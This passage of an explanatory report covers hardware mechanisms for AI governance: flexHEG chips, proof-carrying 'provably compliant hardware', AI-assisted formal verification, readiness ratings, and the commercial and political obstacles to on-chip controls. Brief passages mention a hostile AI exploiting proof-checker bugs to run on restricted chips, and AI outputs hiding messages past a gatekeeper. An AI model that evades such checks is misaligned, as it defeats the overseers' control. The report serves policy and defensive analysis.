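A more basic problem with fully automatic enforcement is that many rules depend on facts a chip can't observe. A model that searches a program for security flaws may do the same calculations whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Developers also can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a processor to check them, especially if someone is trying to deceive it. Where automatic checks aren't enough, a person has to examine some of the information, so the owner loses some privacy.

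Permanent limits on future updates are difficult for a similar reason. To block any update that added surveillance, engineers would need an exact definition of surveillance and an unchangeable layer of firmware that enforced it without error. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably impossible in early versions. Even if it became possible, the people in charge of the rules might not agree to limit their own powers.

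The series therefore treats automatic enforcement as optional. Chips could provide evidence of a violation, and governments would decide how to respond. A simple model in the series suggests that such an agreement could be stable under three conditions. Other countries must detect a violation early enough that the violator has no more than a 75% chance of winning the race to build advanced AI. Governments must believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. They must also value victory no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. These figures describe when cooperation would be rational in the model, but real governments may judge the risks differently or detect violations too late.

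Enforcement would give smaller countries more protection, since even a powerful state couldn't easily abandon the rules on chips it already had. But a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by making new ones without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG would best preserve the original concern for privacy if it were used only for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments from chip owners, and without forced updates. A chip set up this way would still run a forbidden training job unless its owner had made such a commitment, and other governments would have to notice the missing or incriminating evidence and act on it.

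## Hardware that runs only programs proved safe

A flexHEG chip would monitor a program as it runs and could stop it if it broke a rule. A more radical proposal is a chip that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof of good behaviour. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Of all the hardware proposals, this comes nearest to building alignment into the chip, because the proof is supposed to cover what the AI does in the world, while licences and location checks cover only the circumstances in which it runs.

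### Programs that carry their own proof

The proposal extends proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula put forward in a 1998 thesis. The program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, which states exactly, in formal logic, what the program may and may not do. Early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never treats one type of data as another.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant hardware" for any device that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that refuses to fly into buildings and a GPU that refuses to run code without a proof. On such a GPU, a program would start like this:

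1. A regulator publishes a specification. It might require, for example, that a program never send data to an address outside an approved list.
2. The developer, probably with an AI's help, writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small piece of software called a proof checker goes through the proof line by line.
4. If every line is valid, the program runs, and the system records the result so that it need not repeat the check. If any line fails, the chip refuses the program.

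Secure boot also blocks unapproved software, but the signature it checks shows only that someone approved the program, and that person may have missed a flaw. Anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal needs this property because they expect AI systems to write most of the programs and proofs, and some of those systems may be hostile.

### Why checking is easier than finding

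A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an accepted starting point or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker examines one statement at a time, so a proof of 20 statements takes 20 steps to check. Finding the proof is much harder, because with ten possible next statements at every step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> candidate proofs of that length.

Splitting a proof into separate problems greatly reduces the number of candidates to search. With two choices per line, a 40-line proof has 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, or about a trillion. If the two halves can be solved separately, there are 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at this kind of search, while the checker could stay very simple. They cited a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code.

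Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in 11 days. A computer then checked the proof, so nobody has to read it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim about the "only path" on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that a program is safe, there must be some way to make it do harm. A sufficiently capable AI may find a way, and will use it if the AI or its user is malicious. Tests can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain.

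But a program can be safe even if nobody has proved it. Omohundro later made the more plausible claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. The theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the system. A dangerous program can run with a valid proof if the checker or the firmware around it is faulty, the physical chip doesn't match its description, or the specification doesn't rule out the harm.

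### Verifying the software

Progress has been greatest on the software. Davidad credits HACMS, a 2010s project of the US military research agency DARPA, with showing that people can build software with no exploitable bugs. That claim doesn't cover attacks on the supply chain or the physical machine.

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, a million-line graphics driver would take about 2,300 person-years. Davidad lists adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them as work still to be done.

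AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then had to prove that no permitted input could cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4.

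The guarantees are narrower than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives most of the limits:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test entry points in the 123 libraries | Functions that the tests never reach |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failure of its built-in checks | Whether the output is correct, unless a built-in check tests it |
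| Machine | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, GPUs and physical faults |

An image-decoding library could meet this standard and still turn every picture upside down. OpenNET reports that Claude proved something stronger in at least one case, by showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published specification.

RISC-V is also a relatively simple processor design, and Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor that Intel and AMD make. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 is. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions on RISC-V and 316 on x86. The proof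 assumes one particular model of processor and no interference from outside the program, but a hostile owner of an AI chip could interfere.

Verified software can still have bugs. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people have found bugs in the seL4 kernel despite years of expert review. A proof can cover the wrong property or rest on a faulty model of the machine. Keles wants engineers to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The proof checker can also be wrong. People who assess new proofs in Lean now consider whether an AI might have exploited a bug in Lean's core, and a hostile AI trying to run on a restricted chip would have good reason to look for one.

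These problems are manageable for small programs with precisely defined tasks. For instance, firmware for a guarantee processor might have to reject any rule change signed by too few governments, a requirement that is easy to state in logic.

### Matching the chip to its description

Proofs about software assume that the chip carries out each instruction as modeled. Engineers have routinely used automated provers to check chip designs since about 2000, but a chip can still differ from its design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a backdoor that researchers hid in a tiny part of a processor's circuits. A proof about the intended design would not reveal it.

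Their paper lists developing a framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve. Ideally, they want proof that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They cite Intel's SGX as an example of secure hardware already available, but physical attacks later extracted SGX's attestation keys. Perfect software inside the enclave would not have stopped those attacks.

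In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that someone who receives a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no defects or backdoors. He expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspections. If so, the proof would not remove the need for trusted inspectors, a problem flexHEG's designers also ran into.

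Omohundro replied to similar criticism in the discussion under Ammann (2025), *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that engineers already cope with a complicated world by designing things that simple models describe well. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make circuits behave predictably. But Omohundro accepted that security against physical attack needs models of the device and the attacker that go beyond today's practice. Davidad, who is confident about software, calls physical security "less clearly possible".

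*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant after the next revision of physical theory. This worry seems remote for AI chips, since the attacks on SGX used ordinary electronics.

### Stating what counts as safe

Before a checker can test whether a program obeys "do not harm people", someone has to turn the phrase into exact statements about things a computer can represent. Those statements must still rule out the harm when the program acts in the real world.

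Much of the published argument is about machines that make DNA, because Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson objects that nobody can predict whether a new virus would harm people without simulating a whole human body in detail, which is far beyond current science. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

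Supporters have given two answers. Ammann would make the rule stricter than necessary, so that the machine refuses any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells. This would avoid the need to simulate a body, but it would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. Omohundro would have a biosafety board write a list of safe sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The list solves the specification problem by leaving the judgement to experts. A list of approved model weights would do the same for an AI chip.

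Dickson also criticises supporters for promising that failures will never happen. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro helped to write, takes this approach. Its broader framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

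Ammann argues that the world model can be reliable without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The specification doesn't have to define safety completely either. If an AI managed a power grid, the verifier could check only that the AI's next few steps would leave the grid in a state from which a simpler backup system could recover. If sensor readings diverged from the model, the backup would take over.

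These replies work best where scientists already have good models. Ammann suggests power grids and supply chains, but doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because people can use language in too many ways. This limit excludes much of what AI chips now do. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite narrow, well-understood uses to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant answered that the framework was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

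Today's AI models add a further difficulty because they are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights. A proof that the program multiplying the weights never crashes would not show what the model will say. Tegmark and Omohundro consider large networks too messy to verify. They hope that an AI could write out what it has learned as ordinary code with a proof, but they admit that this may work only once AGI exists. Some researchers think that will be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI examine the first one's network and turn what it finds into verified code. Nobody has publicly done either for a large language model.

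Omohundro now emphasises "gatekeepers" instead. The AI can run any computation, but a checker lets out only answers that come with a proof. Ammann adds that an answer could carry a hidden message, and suggests also requiring proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. However, a developer with unrestricted chips could run the same model without a gatekeeper.

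Some useful conditions are easy to specify, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs about cybersecurity alone would be very valuable. For AI chips, Ammann mentions a guarantee that a cluster used no more than a certain amount of computation in a training run. Flexible hardware and licensing schemes aim to enforce similar limits, and proofs could make their software more reliable.

Choosing the right specification has become more important as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this choice is now one of the main bottlenecks. The library project largely avoided the problem by using tests that programmers had already written, and "does not crash" is a much simpler requirement than "does not help anyone build a weapon".

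### How ready the idea is

Formal verification of small security programs is mature. The seL4 kernel is a finished product, and people have built other verified systems on it, so it could rate TRL 8 or 9 in the settings its designers intended. Firmware that guards an AI chip against its owner would be a new use. The proof checker, verified kernel and automated proof-writing all exist separately, but nobody has publicly combined them to decide what an accelerator may run, so the software part of the proposal is at about TRL 3.

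The complete proposal is at TRL 2 at most. Its authors describe a use for provably compliant hardware but still list the theory needed to build it as an open problem. If the specification has to capture safe behaviour by a general-purpose AI, TRL 1 is more accurate, because researchers don't yet know how to write such a specification.

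## Published readiness ratings and the reasons behind them

Two published surveys rate many of these mechanisms, and both place most of the hardware near the bottom for readiness. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, covered twenty mechanisms in April 2026. Nine months earlier, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated a wider range of measures for governments that might want to stop dangerous AI development. All three work at MIRI, which favours such a halt. Neither survey included hardware tests.

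### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari collected proposals from work published between 2022 and 2026, merged those that overlapped and sorted the resulting mechanisms by function. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari placed each mechanism in a readiness band based on its most advanced publicly documented version, and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms appear in two bands because they have an easy version and a hard version.

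These are the ratings for mechanisms that depend on features in or attached to the chip:

| Mechanism | Rating | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by timed replies, in software | Near-term | 4–6 |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Attestation tied to a licence, using commercial TEEs | Near-term | 4–6 |
| The same, but secure against a state that holds the chip | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
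| Proof from a TEE of what an AI chip ran | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Off-switches and remote disablement | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Connection limits built into chips | Speculative | 1 |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | 1 |

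To produce a proof of training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that stretch of training and checks whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. In a version proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware on the chips would make the records and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Nobody has proved that a developer couldn't forge the records.

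No chip-based mechanism reaches the top band, "currently deployable". That band contains only measures that work without adding anything to a chip, such as cloud companies' billing records, measurements of power use, visits by inspectors and export controls.

Ansari also considered who would use each mechanism. A national regulator can order cloud companies to hand over their records, so existing methods are enough for reporting rules like those in the EU's AI Act. A treaty body has a harder job because it must check governments that control their own data centres and may want to cheat. Ansari's core list for a treaty has six items: counting operations on the chip, proofs of training, flexHEG, off-switches, inspections and controls on the supply chain for chipmaking. The first four are at TRL 2 to 3. Ansari's main finding is this mismatch between what a treaty would need most and what is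 ready.

The mismatch is only partial, since inspections are both on the core list and in the top readiness band. Governments could rely on inspectors at the start of a treaty, as they did for nuclear weapons. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, and governments may not want a rival's inspectors in their data centres. The mechanisms that would let governments depend less on inspectors are immature.

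### What a low rating means

Ansari's TRL 2 to 3 band covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. On the official scale, unlike TRL 2, TRL 3 requires laboratory tests of separate components. A mechanism can therefore reach TRL 3 without a complete prototype.

Putting both levels in one band hides large differences. For example, chip licensing and proofs of training get the same rating, even though the main parts of a firmware licence already work in commercial chips and researchers are still looking for a secure way to do proofs of training.

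Ansari gives a mechanism this rating because nobody has shown a prototype, so the low rating can't explain why there are no prototypes. Building one may be very difficult, or nobody may have tried. A single demonstration could move a mechanism to Ansari's top band, because a functional prototype is enough to qualify.

Ratings based on published work also go out of date. Ansari gives a rating of TRL 2 to 3 to using a TEE to prove what an AI chip ran, partly because of the outdated belief that GPU confidential computing couldn't cover several chips. Google DeepMind's pilot four months later suggests that this rating is too low for a TEE that both sides trust, though it is still reasonable for one that must withstand attacks by its owner. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, not a formal expert review, and that secret work by chipmakers or governments may be further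 ahead.

Barnett and colleagues rate readiness as high, medium or low, and call their ratings "preliminary best estimates". "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort. "Low" means that a measure lacks even functional prototypes and that important aspects remain undefined. They give a low rating to monitoring or restricting AI through hardware-enabled mechanisms, tracking chips' location with hardware, and checking that new chips contain the required mechanisms. They rate tracking shipments and inspecting data centres as high.

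The two surveys largely agree, but they are not independent, because Ansari cites the low rating from Barnett and colleagues as evidence when rating on-chip counting. They differ most clearly on location, where Ansari rates the software version as near-term. Developers have since demonstrated timed replies on the H100, which supports Ansari's rating, but the demonstrations worked only when the chip's owner cooperated.

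The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, partly because it includes audits by people. According to the paper, people could verify "today or in the near future" how much computing power a developer uses, how the developer divides it between training and serving users, and where the chips are.

O'Gara and colleagues do not give ratings, but their list of open problems explains more about what is missing. It came out of a workshop in August 2024 that brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Some of the problems are quite specific:

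- In a large training run, only some of the GPUs read the training data. A verifier that wants to check the data has to know which ones to watch.
- If a rule fixes which chips may work together, the operator needs a way to replace a broken chip that doesn't also let in unauthorised ones.
- Some secure data centres have no outside connection, so their chips can't answer a distant server that wants to time their replies.
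- Engineers developed much of today's protection against tampering for smartcards and other small, low-power chips. They have not tested it extensively on chips that draw hundreds of watts.

Outside researchers may struggle to run the tests for the last problem without a chip designer's help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGA results would be useful, but they wouldn't show how well the same protection works at the heat and speed of a leading accelerator.

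### Engineering reasons

The ratings are low partly because chipmakers didn't design commercial security to resist the chip's owner, as the attacks on processor enclaves confirmed. Someone could also compromise a chip during design or manufacture. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined this threat in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, so manufacturers would need several layers.

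CNAS proposed offering a public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips, so that weaknesses would be found early. The Commerce Department could then allow exports to riskier places as the protection improved. This seems sensible, because a mechanism that fails in a public contest does much less damage than one that fails after governments rely on it.

No mechanism is secure enough for a treaty, but that doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated a simple version. A licence that slowed one accelerator in a laboratory would be a working prototype even if a determined owner could defeat it.

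Development time is another engineering reason for the ratings. Estimates vary with how much of the hardware has to change. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) give estimates in addition to those from CNAS and the flexHEG designers. The shortest is Petrie's estimate for firmware, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024).

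| What engineers would add | Time to develop | Time until it is widespread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware for existing chips | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version | Not estimated | *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* |
| A secure processor and sealed enclosure for existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Not estimated | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
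| Stronger security in new chips | Not given separately | 2–5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| A guarantee processor built into new accelerators | 1–4 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| On-chip governance with adequate security | 18 months to 4 years | 5.5–8 years | CNAS, with 4 years added for deployment by Ansari |

Ansari attributes the extra four years to the CNAS report. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* instead interprets that report as estimating four to eight years of development for chips that can resist attacks by a state. If that interpretation is right, the totals in the last row would be too short for the most demanding uses.

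Much of the delay before a mechanism becomes widespread is the wait for owners to replace their old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any hardware scheme during this transition. Old chips may also stay in use longer than planners expect, because high rental prices give owners little reason to retire them. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply.

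However, old chips make up a shrinking share of AI computing power. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the total would grow tenfold in two years. If so, the chips in use at the start would provide only a tenth of the total by the end, and a requirement on new chips would cover most computing power fairly quickly. But at that rate the total also roughly triples each year, so delaying the requirement by a year would add about twice as much ungoverned computing power as already existed.

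All these estimates start from the day engineers begin serious work. If leading chipmakers had begun when CNAS published its report, the hardware could have been ready between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. No leading chipmaker appears to have announced such a project. Long development times can't explain the lack of a firmware prototype, because Petrie's three-month estimate is now more than two and a half years old.

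### Commercial reasons

The security features that work well today, such as Confidential Computing and HSMs, are mostly ones customers wanted to buy. Few companies would pay extra for a chip that reports on them or can be disabled.

AI developers might still want tamper-resistant hardware to protect their models from theft, and insurers might ask for it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers could use monitoring to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who fill data centres with cheaper gaming GPUs. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* argues that if such motives were strong, chipmakers would already have invested more. The post gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, and only about 15% if governments don't push for it. The author admits that these figures come largely from intuition.

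The law has created little demand for trusted hardware either. Ansari examined the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and Britain's voluntary arrangements. All of them rely on developers to report their own computation, and none provides an independent technical check, so developers have no reason to ask for a chip with a trustworthy meter. The Chip Security Act would create demand for location checks, but not for meters or licences.

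Ansari warns against requiring mechanisms that don't yet exist, because nobody could enforce the requirement and regulators would lose credibility, and would have governments pay for the research first. But companies may not start the work until they expect a requirement. CNAS's idea of promising access to export markets in return for specified security features is one possible solution, since it gives companies a reason to begin without making the features compulsory.

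Research funding has been small. The $4.1 million in flexHEG grants recommended in 2024 is less than half the lowest cost estimate for a working system and under 1% of the cost of designing a leading AI chip, which CSIS puts at more than $500 million. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a team demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, but progress then seemed to stall, and no flexHEG projects were active when the post was published.

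More money would help with enclosures, which outside laboratories can build and test. It would help less with features inside the accelerator, because outsiders can't change Nvidia's circuits or sign its firmware. For this reason, CNAS expects chip companies to do most of the research. A lack of money and a lack of cooperation from chipmakers are therefore hard to separate.

### Political reasons

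Chipmakers have reasons to refuse to build these mechanisms that have little to do with engineering. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. The US government had lifted a restriction on H20 sales only weeks before. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors, but public discussion of such features was enough to cause it trouble in China.

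Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to such suspicions in the company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) covered on August 6. He wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," and gave three main arguments. First, a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could exploit. Second, the Clipper chip showed that government access creates weaknesses and drives customers away. Third, owners can't remove a permanent hardware control, as they can optional software such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

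Supporters such as CNAS reply that on-chip governance needs neither hidden monitoring nor insecure backdoors. CNAS notes that iPhones already use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps. It would also apply the rules mainly to data-centre AI chips. The GPUs in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars would remain outside the scheme, which addresses much of Nvidia's concern about them.

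Nvidia's GPUs already depend on a key that Nvidia holds, because they won't run firmware the company hasn't signed. But a GPU with valid firmware keeps working without further action from Nvidia, while a chip with an expiring licence stops if the authority refuses to renew it, loses its key or comes under attack. Petrie's proposals for copying and dividing the keys would reduce the risk from this single point of failure, but nobody has tested them at the scale of a national chip supply.

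Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, moving away from the voluntary model that Reber defended. The requirement is still consistent with Reber's opposition to kill switches, because the software can't disable a GPU.

Governments that buy American chips may object too. CSIS compares them to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed out of buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software. Customers with similar worries about AI chips could turn to suppliers in Europe, Israel or China. If a control drove them away, the United States would have less influence over AI.

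IFP argues that trustworthy verification would make it feasible to export chips more widely. If the seller could confirm how a customer used the chips, it would have less reason to refuse the sale. O'Gara and colleagues agree that this is possible, but think governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relaxed existing controls. Buyers would then have to accept monitoring before any controls were relaxed, with no guarantee that they would be.

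*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs licences is in effect the governing authority, regardless of the official rules. The holder could be a regulator, an independent custodian or a group whose members must sign together. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a country's nuclear plants remotely. A body with such power over AI chips would therefore go well beyond the usual model for an AI treaty.

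The most common answer is to share the key, which is partly an engineering task. Systems that require several signatures are routine in cryptography, but nobody has built one for AI training. Ansari lists basic questions that the proposals leave open, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one government doesn't respond. Letting one refusal block a licence would allow any member to shut down everyone's chips, while majority rule would require the minority to trust its rivals. Because engineers can build either system but only governments can choose between them, Ansari rates the technology for remote disablement "requires R&D" and the politics "speculative".

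### Whether the mechanisms are worth building

Sceptics think the effort may be wasted even if engineers succeed, because controlling chips will matter less. One reason is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Ansari cites Hooker's conclusion that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Ansari also cites Prateek Puri, who found that models far below the thresholds can already pose significant risks. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of harmless work by universities and businesses.

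Their other reason is that developers may no longer need to train a model in one place. According to a RAND analysis, a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 were spread across several continents and exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the activity harder to recognise from network traffic. The strongest objection in Ansari's survey comes from Milton Mueller, who argues that AI is "just distributed computing". On this view, governing AI would require controlling computing in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

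O'Gara and colleagues expect that distributed training will weaken limits on cluster size and reports about a whole training run the most. It would weaken licences and location checks less, because each chip still needs a licence and has a location however far it is from the others. Mueller's argument is also weaker for now than it sounds, because frontier developers still depend on specialised chips rather than on computing in general.

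The H100's rental price is some evidence against the claim that efficient algorithms are making chips less important. If developers could do without large numbers of chips, a three-year-old chip should have become cheaper to rent. But smaller groups could still reach last year's abilities on modest hardware, even while demand at the frontier is high. Hardware controls could therefore slow the most advanced developers while doing little to stop older capabilities from spreading. Whether that is enough depends on whether the greatest danger comes from the newest AI models or from wide access to slightly older ones.

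Supporters reply that governments have a rare opportunity that may not last. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips, and a small group of allied countries controls most of the supply chain. If these countries agreed, they could require a feature in nearly all leading AI chips. CNAS found that chip manufacturing capacity was still the main limit on AI expansion in May 2026, so the few companies that make the chips have considerable influence.

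Ansari estimates that this opportunity could close by about 2032 if distributed training improves quickly and China builds its own advanced chip factories, or about 2036 if these changes come more slowly. These are rough scenarios, and experts disagree about how close China is to independence in chipmaking. Some think it is years or decades away, while others point to Chinese chips that are approaching recent Western designs. By Ansari's figures for development and deployment, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, too late for the pessimistic scenario but in time for the optimistic one.

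Supporters also argue for building the mechanisms before deciding whether to use them. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to create options that governments can later adopt or reject, because nobody can design and install new hardware during a crisis. CNAS says that governments need not use the features as soon as chips contain them. Nvidia's objection applies even to an unused off-switch, since an attacker or a future government could activate it. But the disagreement is about installing controls in products. A laboratory prototype would give nobody power over a customer's chips, and would help show whether the low ratings reflect difficult engineering or a lack of effort.
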